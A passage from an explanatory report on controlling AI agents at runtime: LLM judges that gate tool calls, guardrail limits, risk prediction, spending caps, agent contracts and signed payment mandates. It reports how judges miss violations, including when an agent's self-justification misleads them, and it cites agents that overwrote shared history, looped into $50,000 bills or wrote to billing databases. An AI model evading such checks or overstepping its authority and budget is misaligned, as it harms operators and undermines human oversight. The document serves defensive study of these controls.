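The second stage reduces false blocks but raises the miss rate. If false blocks were independent, the first stage alone would almost certainly produce at least one in an episode of 50 permitted calls, while both stages together would do so in only about 18% of such episodes. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it represents about nine of 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

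In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic also found that the judge did worse on these cases when it received the agent's messages and the tools' output. An agent's explanation of why an action is safe can mislead the judge, so the judge gets only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Removing the user's messages as well reduced misses further, but the judge then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

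After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method without working around the restriction. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person. A false block therefore usually requires the agent to make one more attempt rather than abandon the task.

Later tests produced different miss rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research firm inserted one clearly dangerous command into the approval prompts shown to each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the judge blocked 937 (89%), missing 11%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The judge missed 12% of these attacks, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the rate to expect on real traffic.

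In a separate evaluation of prompt injection, no attack succeeded against three Claude models with the judge switched on. But the company's latest models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09% without the judge, so that test included almost no attacks that the judge needed to stop.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with much less favourable results. The test placed things the agent was allowed to touch next to similar things it was not. Across 253 actions, the system missed 81.0% of violations and blocked 19.8% of permitted actions. Some violations were of a type that skips the judge, but even among actions that should have reached it, the miss rate was 70.3%.

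The tests used different versions of the product, but they differed mainly in the kind of violation. An obviously destructive command is easier to recognise than a command that deletes the wrong one of two similar folders. With *q* = 0.02 and 50 steps, a miss rate of 7% gives an episode risk of about 7%, and a miss rate of 81% gives about 56%. The procurement company can therefore learn little from a published miss rate unless the violations in the test resemble the emails its own agent sends.

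### The NIST result on prompt guardrails

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. The proof, from Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true statement.

The argument concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits". If a checker could prove such a statement for some prompt and a very large *n*, a short program could search all prompts and proofs until it found such a proof, then print the prompt. That program would be shorter than *n* bits, which contradicts the statement. The checker therefore cannot prove any such statement once *n* is large enough, although infinitely many are true.

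Vassilev concludes that some prompts will evade any policy. This goes further than the proof, in which the unprovable statement is about the length of a program, not whether the prompt breaks the policy. A gate that blocks everything is a finite guardrail that no prompt can evade. Wording also cannot defeat exact rules such as the €5,000 threshold. Practical experience supports the conclusion better, because people can express the same harmful request in endless ways and attackers keep finding wordings that judges miss. This experience, as much as the theorem, supports Vassilev's advice that organisations should search for new attacks before others find them and keep updating their checks. NIST adds that they should plan to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

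### Acting on predicted risk

A judge that examines one action at a time may intervene too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that starts boiling water and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. Each step is harmless on its own, but the danger of fire grows the longer the stove stays on unattended. The ProbGuard system, which He and Yu discuss under its earlier name, Pro2Guard, estimates the probability that the agent will reach an unsafe state and intervenes before it does.

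An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away longer than a set time. Each combination of answers is a state, and the expert marks some states as unsafe. The system then records runs of the agent and counts how often one state follows another. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of those cases, which gives a probability of 16.85%. A small correction keeps the system from treating possible but unobserved transitions as impossible.

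From these probabilities, the system calculates the chance of staying safe from each state *s*:

*P*(*s*) = Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*) × *P*(*s*′).

The sum covers every possible next state *s*′, and *P* is 0 for unsafe states. The formula averages over all the ways the run could continue. If *P* falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the run or adds a warning to the agent's prompt. At a threshold of 0.9, for example, it intervenes when *P* is 0.86, because the 14% chance of an unsafe outcome exceeds the permitted 10%. Raising the threshold therefore makes ProbGuard stricter, whereas it makes a judge that scores violations more lenient.

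The ProbGuard team tested the method on simulated household tasks with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe runs, but the robot completed only about one task in ten. The warning gave better results than stopping at a threshold of 0.5 on both safety and task completion, because the agent often found a safe way to continue. However, the warning doesn't guarantee safety, since the agent can ignore it.

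In a driving simulator, whose control software does not use a language model, the same method warned of the violation before it happened in all seven test scenarios. The earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, at a threshold of 0.7, but that threshold also raised a false alarm in every safe run. A threshold of 0.3 raised no false alarms, but its warnings came between 15.84 and 0.01 seconds ahead, and 0.01 seconds is too short for any response.

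The probabilities are rough. ProbGuard used 30 recorded runs per scenario, but by its own analysis, it would need between 530 and about 100,000 in the household tasks to guarantee an error of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. The method also assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state. For the procurement agent, a model with the states "email drafted" and "email sent" would assign the same risk to a first draft and a draft written after three refusals, unless the expert added a condition for earlier refusals. Because the system learns from runs recorded before deployment and does not update its probabilities, it has little basis for predicting how an agent will behave after a warning.

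## Limits on cost and resources

The procurement company's fifth rule, at most €5.00 of model time per task, is difficult to enforce because the price of a model call depends partly on how much the model writes, which nobody knows until the call has finished. A gate can read the price of an order before the order goes out, but for a model call it must either estimate the cost in advance or wait for the real cost and risk reacting too late.

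### How agents overspend

Providers charge for each token a model reads or writes. A token is a unit of text, usually a little shorter than a word. An agent normally sends the record of the episode back to the model at every step, so each step costs more than the one before. If every step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, the model has read 110,000 tokens in total after 10 steps and 1.64 million after 40, so four times as many steps cost almost 15 times as much. Discounts for repeated text reduce this increase but don't remove it.

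*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 110 reports about cost control from the public issue trackers of agent-software projects, including 63 confirmed cases of overspending. The largest group, 27 reports, concerned retry loops, in which an agent or the software around it keeps repeating a failed step. Another 22 concerned costs that users could not see properly, 13 concerned growing context, and 11 concerned agents that hand work to sub-agents. These counts are rough because a second person who sorted the reports by cause often disagreed with the original sorting. They also don't show how common overspending is, because Khan searched for projects and reports that mentioned it.

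Some of the bugs came from features meant to save money. One user of Claude Code spent $235 in four days because of a loop in the function that shortens the agent's record. In another product, a component that observed the agent's work sent up to 2 million tokens to a model in a single call. Developers often fixed such bugs within days of a report, but Khan found none that they fixed before it had cost a user money.

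A token count doesn't include the cost of tools. A web search, a credit check or a rented server has its own price, and if an agent retries a failed search ten times, the operator may be charged for all ten.

### Fifteen thousand calls in under an hour

In one of the costliest agent failures that Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy, describes, a financial-services provider's agent ran up a bill of about $50,000 in under an hour, with no attacker involved. The provider had deployed the agent to resolve anomalies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent then tried one correction after another, making more than 15,000 paid calls. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells the case from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) and a news report, *One runaway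 AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026).

The agent made at least four calls a second and spent more than $800 a minute. At about $3.30 a call, a $500 cap would have stopped it after roughly 150 calls, in well under a minute. The agent could also write directly to the company's billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions. A cap would have been less effective against this damage, some of which could have happened in the first 150 calls, so the company also needed to restrict what the agent could change.

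Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, cite a slower case from late 2025. Two of the four agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the team discovered the problem when it received a $47,000 bill. The bill was similar to the accounting agent's but grew by only about $3 a minute. A daily spending email would have limited the loss to a few thousand dollars, whereas the accounting agent had finished spending before one could go out.

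In a VentureBeat survey of 107 enterprises, 21% relied only on monitoring after the event and had no way to stop an agent's spending in real time (Plumb, 2026, *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*). The share varied little with company size, at 18% among enterprises with at least 10,000 employees and 23% among smaller ones. Even if the sample were random, the true overall share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%.

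The survey may also understate the problem. Of the other respondents, 30% used budget caps or throttling built into their platforms, 25% had built their own gateways, and about a quarter sent heavy work to cheaper models. The four answers total about 100%, so respondents seem to have given one each. A cheaper model lowers the price of each call but doesn't stop a loop, so some of that last group may have no real-time stop either.

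### Alerts, stops and reservations

Suppose the procurement agent has spent €4.60 of its €5.00 limit and its next call could cost up to €0.60. An alert notifies someone of the spending but lets the agent continue. A stop after crossing blocks calls only once the total has reached €5.00, so this call goes ahead and the total can reach €5.20. A reservation requires the full €0.60 to be set aside before the call. That would exceed the limit, so the gate blocks the call.

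The difference grows when the agent makes several calls at once, for the same reason that simultaneous orders can exceed a vendor's cap:

| Control | Highest total, one call at a time | Highest total, four calls at once |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | No limit | No limit |
| Stop after crossing | €5.20 | €7.00 |
| Reservation | €4.60 | €4.60 |

These totals assume the agent has already spent €4.60. A rule that stops the agent only after it crosses the limit would do slightly worse if spending were already at €4.99, because four simultaneous calls could then take the total to €7.39.

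A reservation works like the hold that a hotel places on a credit card. Let *S* be the amount spent, *H* the total of all current reservations, *m* the maximum cost of the next call, and *B* the budget. The gate admits the call only if

*S* + *H* + *m* ≤ *B*.

The gate then adds *m* to *H*. When the call ends, the gate subtracts *m* from *H* and adds the actual cost to *S*. For example, if the total is €4.00, a call that reserves €0.60 prevents a second call of the same size from starting. If the first call costs only €0.20, the total becomes €4.20 and the second call can start.

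The gate has to reserve money for each call as well as check that the budget can cover it. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, distinguishes a reservation from a "preflight" check, which rejects a call that would exceed the budget but sets nothing aside. With €4.20 already spent, four simultaneous calls of up to €0.60 each would all pass a preflight check, and together they could take the total to €6.60. *Agent libOS* also covers calls whose outcome is unclear, for instance because the connection broke. If it cannot measure what the call used, it charges the maximum. If it can establish that the call never started, it releases the reservation.

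The maximum cost depends on the length of the prompt and the caller's limit on the length of the answer. At €2 per million tokens read and €20 per million tokens written, a prompt of 100,000 tokens costs €0.20 and an answer of up to 20,000 tokens costs at most €0.40, so the maximum is the €0.60 in the example.

Khan tested reservations on a retry loop from the catalogue, with a cap of two US cents. Five other controls, including step limits and spending checks made after each call, let the agent exceed the cap in all 30 of their runs. With reservations, the agent never exceeded it. However, the test counted any excess, and a single call can use up much of a two-cent budget but would hardly matter under a cap of €500. The result for step limits matters more, because they count calls and not money. In a related test with a smaller cap, they let spending reach about 14 times the cap in the worst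 case.

Khan's system uses the programming language Rust to protect the budget from certain coding mistakes, but this did not change the totals when only one agent was running. A four-line Python counter that used the same cost estimates also stayed within the cap in all 30 runs.

### What a reservation costs

A gate that overestimates the cost of calls will refuse some that the agent could afford. Khan's default method typically reserved two and a half times the actual cost, and the average was about six times because some estimates were far too high. Suppose a call reserves €0.60 but would cost €0.10. Once €4.45 of a €5 budget is used, the gate refuses the call, although the remaining €0.55 would cover five such calls.

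Better estimates reduce the waste. A version that learned from earlier calls typically reserved about 2.1 times the actual cost. Counting tokens exactly brought the reservation to nearly the actual cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. This is many times slower than the rule checks described earlier, so exact counting makes most sense for long and expensive calls.

A reservation also fails if the supposed maximum is too low. Khan's guarantee assumes that the estimate never undercounts the prompt, that the provider never bills for more output than the caller's limit, and that prices stay the same during the session. According to Khan, the output limit does not hold for "reasoning" models, because providers also bill for the hidden tokens these models produce before they answer. For such models, Khan recommends the provider's own settings for the amount of reasoning as the main control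 and the reservation as a second one.

Refusing the last call can leave a task half finished. If the procurement agent has ordered laptops but not yet recorded the order in the project file, the company will have no record of why they were ordered. One solution is to make the agent stop new work once it has spent, say, €4.50 and keep the rest of the budget for saving its results and telling the user what remains to be done.

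### Ye and Tan's agent contract

A budget needs a task to belong to, an owner who can cancel it, and a way to tell whether the task succeeded. Ye and Tan combine these in an agent contract, a machine-readable agreement with seven parts:

*C* = (*I*, *O*, *S*, *R*, *T*, Φ, Ψ)

The right-hand column of the table fills in a contract for the procurement agent.

| Part | What it specifies | Laptop purchase |
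|---|---|---|
| *I*: input | What the agent receives | A request for ten laptops |
| *O*: output | The form and minimum quality of the result | A purchase order and a comparison of quotes |
| *S*: skills | The tools and abilities it may use | Vendor list, quote search, ordering |
| *R*: resources | A budget for each resource | €5.00 of model time, 50 tool calls |
| *T*: time | A start and a maximum duration | Two hours from 14:00 |
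| Φ: success criteria | Conditions with weights | Order placed, quotes compared, summary sent |
| Ψ: termination conditions | Events that end the contract in any case | Budget used up, time over, cancellation |

The contract counts as fulfilled when the weights of the conditions the agent has met add up to at least a threshold θ. If placing the order has a weight of 0.5, comparing quotes 0.3 and sending the summary 0.2, a threshold of 0.7 would let the agent fulfil the contract without comparing any quotes. A company that considers all three conditions essential can require them all by setting θ to 1.

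Each contract begins as *drafted*. It becomes *active* once someone starts it and the resources are available, and it then ends in one of four states:

- *fulfilled*, if the agent meets the success criteria within its limits;
- *violated*, if it exhausts a resource first;
- *expired*, if it runs out of time;
- *terminated*, if someone cancels it.

The definitions leave a few cases open. Spending exactly €5.00 satisfies the budget, which allows spending up to the limit, but also triggers the *violated* state, which begins when spending reaches the limit. Human approval is a bigger gap, because Ye and Tan leave contracts that involve it to future work. If a manager approves the €6,200 laptop order just after 16:00, the two-hour contract has already expired. The company has to decide whether the clock keeps running while the agent waits for approval.

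While a contract is active, a monitor calculates what percentage of each limit the agent has used and reports the highest. After 30 minutes and €4.60, the agent has used 25% of its time and 92% of its money, so the monitor reports 92%. The software can show this figure to the agent so that the agent writes shorter answers or skips optional searches. Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which models often exceeded tight budgets stated only in the prompt. An external monitor therefore also tracks consumption after each action and halts the agent when it crosses a limit. This is a stop after crossing, as defined above, and Ye and Tan acknowledge that it cannot prevent a single expensive call from exceeding the budget.

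### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

An agent that hands parts of its task to sub-agents could multiply its budget by giving each of them the full €5.00. Ye and Tan rule this out with a "conservation law". For every resource, the budgets of the sub-agents must add up to no more than the parent's budget:

Σ *bⱼ* ≤ *B*.

They suggest reserving 10% to 15% of the budget for coordination and surprises. With a 10% reserve on a €5 budget, three sub-agents could receive €1.50 each. If one finishes after spending €0.90, its unused €0.60 is added to the €0.50 reserve, making €1.10 available to a sub-agent that needs more.

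*Concordat* (2026) describes a programming tool that subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's when the parent hands over work. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with €5.00 that gave a sub-agent minus €1.00 would have ended up with €6.00. The next version rejected them. The tool also prevents a sub-agent from having unlimited use of a resource that is limited for its parent. *Agent libOS* instead charges every operation to the sub-agent, its parent and all agents further up the chain.

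Sub-agents that run at the same time can also spend the same money twice if each checks a shared counter before the others have updated it. When Khan reproduced this mistake, the sub-agents exceeded the shared budget in all 30 runs. They never exceeded it in three versions that handled the budget correctly, one of which used a lock to let only one sub-agent at a time change the counter. The Rust system has an advantage here because a program that tries to use the same budget twice does not compile. But it helps only programs written in Rust, and most of the projects in Khan's catalogue use Python.

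### Four experiments with contracts

Ye and Tan tested their contracts in four experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, which newer models have since overtaken.

| Task | Cases | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing code | 70 | 90% fewer tokens; success 52.9% with contracts, 60.0% without |
| Research by three agents | 50 | Allocated budgets never exceeded the total |
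| Logic puzzles | 50 | Success rose from 70% to 86% with more time and reasoning |
| Crisis messages | 24 | 23% fewer tokens, no significant difference in quality |

In the code experiment, one agent wrote a program, and another tested it and either approved it or asked for changes. The agents attempted each of the 70 problems twice. With a contract, they had at most 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and their prompts showed how much they had used, while without one they had up to six rounds and no token limit. Average token use was 34,606 without contracts and 3,461 with them, and the variance was 525 times lower with contracts. A few very long runs probably account for much of the difference, because the standard deviation without contracts was about 73,000 tokens, about twice the average.

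The token budget cannot have produced the saving. Given the average and variance that Ye and Tan report, no run with a contract can have used more than about 30,000 tokens, so none reached the 50,000-token limit. The saving must have come from the limits on rounds and model calls, the prompts, or some combination of these. A company that copied only the 50,000-token budget might save much less.

Of 70 problems, the agents solved 37 with contracts and 42 without. Ye and Tan report that this difference of 7.1 percentage points is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13), but the sample is too small to show that contracts do no harm. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 16 points to a rise of about 2. Some loss would be unsurprising, because an agent that has to stop after three rounds cannot use later rounds to fix its program.

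The research experiment used a researcher, an analyst and a report writer with a combined budget of at most 100,000 tokens. The software checks the sum of the budgets before allocating them, so, as expected, they never exceeded the total in 50 trials. However, one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. If the other two had used the remaining 60,000, the group would have reached 116,000 and broken the overall limit, although every allocation was correct. Reserving tokens before each call would address this.

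The quality of the reports also varied less with contracts. The variance was 26.7 times lower, but only 1.4 times lower after excluding one disastrous report from the group without contracts.

For the logic puzzles, Ye and Tan compared three contracts with each other:

| Contract | Time limit | Reasoning tokens | Runs that timed out | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 30 seconds | 0 | 26% | 70% |
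| Economical | 60 seconds | 718 | 14% | 76% |
| Balanced | 90 seconds | 1,519 | 10% | 86% |

From the urgent to the balanced contract, success rose by 16 points and timeouts fell by the same amount. If timeouts counted as failures, the agent solved about 95% of the puzzles it finished under both contracts. The longer time limit could therefore explain the whole improvement, and the extra reasoning may have added nothing. Ye and Tan instead treat the difference between the contracts as a trade-off between resources and quality.

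The crisis experiment gave agents a minimum quality score and a limit on rounds. One agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own draft and never submitted it, while the agent with a contract completed the same task. This illustrates how a limit can help an agent finish, though it happened in only one of 24 scenarios.

### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits cover

Model providers can enforce a spending limit that the agent's own software cannot bypass, since every paid call goes through their servers. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes a spend alert, which sends a notification while requests continue, from a hard limit, which makes further requests fail. Customers can set a monthly hard limit for the whole organisation or for one project. OpenAI warns that enforcement is "not instantaneous", so spending can slightly exceed the limit. OpenAI returns different error codes for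 a hard limit, its own ceiling on a customer's usage, and exhausted prepaid credit. Repeating a refused request doesn't help in any of these cases, so an agent's software should recognise the codes and end the task, or it may get stuck retrying.

The hard limit has not always worked this way. When OpenAI introduced projects, Willison noted in *OpenAI* that the settings page said requests above a project's cap would be rejected. A customer later wrote in the forum thread *Project limits not being respected* that OpenAI support had confirmed that project limits now only sent notifications. In another thread, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a customer reported that a project had spent $1,800 despite a $1,000 cap, and others disagreed about whether the caps still worked. These are individual accounts, and the current documentation again describes an enforced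 limit. A company can check whether the limit is enforced by giving a test project a cap of a few dollars and trying to exceed it.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets a monthly spending maximum for each standard tier of customer: $500 for Start, $1,000 for Build and $200,000 for Scale. Customers can choose a lower limit for the organisation or for a "workspace", a subdivision similar to OpenAI's project. When a customer reaches the tier's maximum, requests fail until the next month unless the customer obtains a higher limit. However, a limit on the default workspace might not count or stop usage from Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, although the organisation's limit does apply.

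How well these limits would contain a runaway agent depends on their size. An agent that spent $800 a minute would reach the Build maximum in about 75 seconds, which would also stop all of the company's other agents. The same agent would take more than four hours to reach the Scale maximum, so a $50,000 bill would not trigger it. Request limits would not help either, because Anthropic's standard limits allow at least 1,000 requests a minute for every model and the accounting agent averaged about 250.

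Anthropic also offers a gateway that companies can run between their developers and Claude, with a daily, weekly or monthly spending cap for each developer. The gateway checks the developer's spending before each request but adds the request's cost only after the response. A request can therefore take spending past the cap before the gateway blocks further ones, and several simultaneous requests could exceed the cap together. The gateway warns developers when they have spent 75% and 95% of their cap. It also counts the cost of interrupted responses toward the cap, so developers can't avoid it by cancelling each response just before the end.

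If the gateway cannot reach its database within two seconds, it fails open by default. Anthropic explains that this keeps a database failure from interrupting everyone's work. Customers can make it fail closed instead, and a company that runs agents overnight has more reason to do so, because nobody is watching the spending and few people need the service then.

None of these controls can enforce the procurement company's rule, because they limit organisations, projects, workspaces or developers over periods of a day or more, while the rule applies to each task. The company needs its own per-task counter, preferably with reservations, and can use the provider's monthly limit as a backup.

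### Charges that arrive late

A model provider's limit also doesn't cover what an agent spends elsewhere, such as on rented cloud servers. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud records the request for a new server within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later. Automatic budget controls that rely on billing data can therefore react hours too late. InfoQ gives the example of $14,000 in model charges made with a stolen access key.

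The remedy is to act on the request instead of waiting for the charge. A gate can keep a price list for tools, reserve the price before each call, and require approval for any tool not on the list. Servers need one more rule because they keep costing money after the agent has finished. At €2 an hour, a server left running on Friday evening has cost €120 by Monday morning. The gate should therefore reserve the cost of the longest time the server is allowed to run and require an automatic shutdown at the end of it.

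## Limits on authority: mandates, contracts and human approval

An agent that stays within its budget can still commit the company to something nobody authorised. The procurement agent holds credentials for the purchasing system, so it can order €50,000 of office chairs, but it may do so only if the company has delegated that authority to it.

### Access and authority

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes what an agent can do from what it has authority to do. For example, a broker may offer credit to a trading account whose owner has forbidden the agent to borrow. Conversely, an agent may have authority to place an order when the account doesn't contain enough money. A gate therefore has to check authority separately, because a working login and a sufficient balance don't establish it.

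Authority can also depend on the particular case. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, describe an insurer whose software lets a junior underwriter issue any policy, but whose rules require a senior colleague's approval for a property portfolio worth $8.2 million. The junior underwriter lacks what Bhadane and colleagues call "standing", the right to make this decision in this case.

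Companies often leave limits on authority to an employee's judgement. Shajari points out that employees restrain themselves partly because they have professional obligations and could lose their jobs, and that agents have no equivalent reasons. A company that replaces an employee with an agent may therefore have to write down limits that it never needed to state before.

Internal limits also have little effect once an order has left the company. In many legal systems, an order can bind a company even if its representative had no permission to place it, as long as the supplier could reasonably believe the representative had permission. The gate therefore has to stop the order before the supplier receives it.

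### Which clauses of a supplier agreement a gate can check

A legal contract is an agreement between parties. If they disagree about its terms, a court interprets them in light of the circumstances, often long after the event. A machine-readable contract, such as Ye and Tan's agent contract, is a set of conditions that a program evaluates while the agent runs. Suppose the procurement company has a supply agreement with its laptop vendor and wants the gate to enforce it:

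| Clause | Test in the gate | Question the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| At most €650 per laptop | Unit price ≤ €650 | Does the price include tax and delivery? |
| At most 40 laptops per quarter | Laptops already ordered + this order ≤ 40 | Do returned laptops count? |
| Agreement ends on 31 March 2027 | Order date ≤ 31 March 2027 | May an order placed that day arrive in April? |
| Vendor makes "reasonable efforts" to deliver within ten days | None | What was reasonable during a shortage? |

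The price, quantity and expiry clauses can be turned into tests because each compares a number or a date with a fixed limit. Someone at the company has to answer the open questions before writing the tests, and those answers don't bind the vendor. If the two sides disagree about delivery costs, a court will interpret the agreement, not the gate's code.

Whether the vendor made "reasonable efforts" depends on facts such as how much stock it had and what faster delivery would have cost. The company could set an alert for any delivery that takes longer than ten days, but a vendor can be late despite reasonable efforts, so the alert can only prompt someone to investigate. The clause also governs the vendor's conduct, whereas the gate controls only the company's agent.

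Bhadane and colleagues similarly limit what software decides about evidence. Their software can establish whether a required document is present, where it came from, and whether it agrees with other recorded facts. A person decides whether a professional assessment is correct, because the software can't establish that.

### A signed mandate, from instruction to payment

Payment systems are designed for a person to click "buy", so a merchant who receives an order from an agent can't tell whether anyone authorised it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, addresses this with mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and pay for.

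AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, which supplies the card or other means of payment, and to the companies that process the payment. Each type has an open form, which sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, and a closed form, which authorises one specific purchase. Users sign the closed mandates directly if they are present, or sign open ones if they want the agent to work alone.

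The specification's sample data describe a pair of limited-edition gold trainers. Suppose the user has asked the agent to buy one pair in women's size 9 from a shop called Demo Merchant for at most $200, and doesn't want to wait. The purchase then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate allows one pair of these shoes from this shop. The payment mandate allows up to $200 to the same shop and includes a hash of the checkout mandate, which is a short code that would change if anyone altered the text.
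2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model, shows both mandates to the user. The user confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs them. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so only an agent with the matching private key can use them. In the sample, they expire after one hour.
3. The user leaves. The agent finds the shoes for $199, and the merchant creates and signs a checkout that lists the item and the price.
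4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain a hash of the merchant's checkout.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks the signatures, the payee and the amount. Because $199 is within the limit, it issues a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant. The merchant confirms that the hash matches the checkout it created, and that the item, quantity and shop are within the user's limits. It then starts the payment.
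7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The processor and the merchant return signed receipts.

AP2 requires deterministic code for all these checks, even at a merchant that uses a language model to talk to customers. A web page might lead the agent to choose a $900 pair, but the credential provider would reject the payment because it exceeds the $200 limit. That limit appears only in the payment mandate, so the merchant doesn't need to know it.

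A merchant that can't tell whether a purchase satisfies the user's limits can ask the user to come back. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the merchant or credential provider sends an error reporting an unresolved constraint, and the user must then approve the closed mandates directly.

The procurement company could express most of its spending rules in this format. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists constraints on payees, amounts, dates and total budgets. An open mandate with a maximum of €5,000 per payment would cover small orders, but a manager would have to sign for the €6,200 laptop order. The daily cap takes more work, because AP2's budget is a total for the whole mandate and doesn't reset each day. The company could issue a new mandate for each vendor every day, with a budget of €20,000.

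### What a mandate leaves unprotected

A mandate proves what the user signed, which may differ from what the user wanted. The agent drafts the text, so if it writes size 8 by mistake and the user doesn't notice, every later check will still pass. The signed documents would show that the merchant delivered what the mandate specified. AP2 leaves dispute resolution to others, so the documents are evidence but don't determine who pays.

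Protection against using one mandate twice also depends partly on the agent. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. But the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, which could ignore the rule. A credential provider that records which mandates it has accepted would offer better protection.

Implementers also have to check units. AP2 states payment amounts in cents, so the $199 shoes appear as 19900, but its sample budget of 1000.00 seems to be in whole dollars. A program that compared the two without converting them would block spending above $10 on a $1,000 budget.

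The protections apply only where companies have adopted them. AP2 is an optional extension to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping through agents. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the extension is active only when the business and the shopping platform both support it.

Other formats are in development. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry association for authentication standards, announced in April that it would develop specifications based on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. EMVCo, the technical body responsible for chip card specifications, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would give the companies involved in a card payment access to information about what the consumer authorised. Until the industry agrees on common rules,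 merchants may have to support several formats.

### Authority that depends on current evidence

A mandate fixes the agent's authority until the mandate expires, but the reasons for granting that authority may stop applying sooner. Shajari cites an example from the security organisation OWASP in which a procurement agent obtains authorisation for a purchase, someone then lowers the user's spending limit, and the agent completes the purchase with the old authorisation.

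Shajari's proposal, from November 2026, recalculates an agent's authority when relevant conditions change. The owner first sets a ceiling that the agent can never exceed. Below the ceiling, the agent's authority depends on evidence, such as test results. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

*χₑ*(*t*) = Valid(*e*, *t*) ∧ Applicable(*e*, *Xₜ*),

where *Xₜ* is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. Validity concerns the evidence itself, for example whether a test report is genuine and up to date. Applicability concerns whether the conditions of the test still hold. A report that the procurement agent buys laptops reliably could be perfectly valid and still say nothing about how well it would lease vehicles.

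The software works out which claims the evidence supports, and a human-written policy translates those claims into limits. Each time the limits change, a version number called the "epoch" goes up by one. Every authorised action carries the epoch in which the agent obtained the authorisation, so a gate can detect outdated authorisations.

Shajari tested the design with a trading agent and a simulated broker. The owner's ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the policy let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 on its own. Shajari then switched the market to conditions in which nobody had evaluated the agent. The limit fell to $1,000, and the agent could only propose practice orders for a person to approve. The agent's model, tools and credentials had not changed. When the market returned to normal, the software restored the agent's authority.

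Further tests covered other parts of the design:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent presents an order authorised before its limits fell | The gate rejects the order, and the broker never receives it |
| Someone replaces the agent's model | Authority shrinks, because the evidence concerned the old model |
| Someone changes the colours of the dashboard | Nothing changes, and earlier authorisations remain usable |
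| Same unfamiliar market, cautious policy | Limit of $1,000, no live trading |
| Same unfamiliar market, tolerant policy | Limit of $5,000, live trading continues |

The last two rows used identical evidence, so evidence about an agent doesn't determine how much authority it should have. Someone at the company still has to choose the policy and take responsibility for it.

In these tests, the program was told directly that the market had changed. A real trading company would need a monitor to detect a disruption, and the limit would stay at $10,000 until it did. The prototype also can't stop an order if the agent's authority changes after the gate's check but before the broker executes it. Shajari suggests reducing an agent's authority when its own behaviour deteriorates, for instance when it drifts from its task or stops following policy, but did not test this.

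### Runtime Assurance Contracts

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes a machine-readable contract that makes reviewers' availability one of its conditions. A Runtime Assurance Contract, first described in September 2026, has six parts:

*C* = ⟨*B*, *K*, Π, *H*, *E*, *G*⟩

| Part | What it specifies | Laptop order |
|---|---|---|
| *B*: boundary | Whether an action is allowed, needs review or is forbidden | Orders above €5,000 need review |
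| *K*: eligibility | Which component may perform which task | Only the tested model version may place orders |
| Π: transitions | What happens after each result | Refresh an old quote, then ask a manager |
| *H*: human authority | Who reviews, by when, and with what capacity | A purchasing manager, within two hours, up to 20 orders a day |
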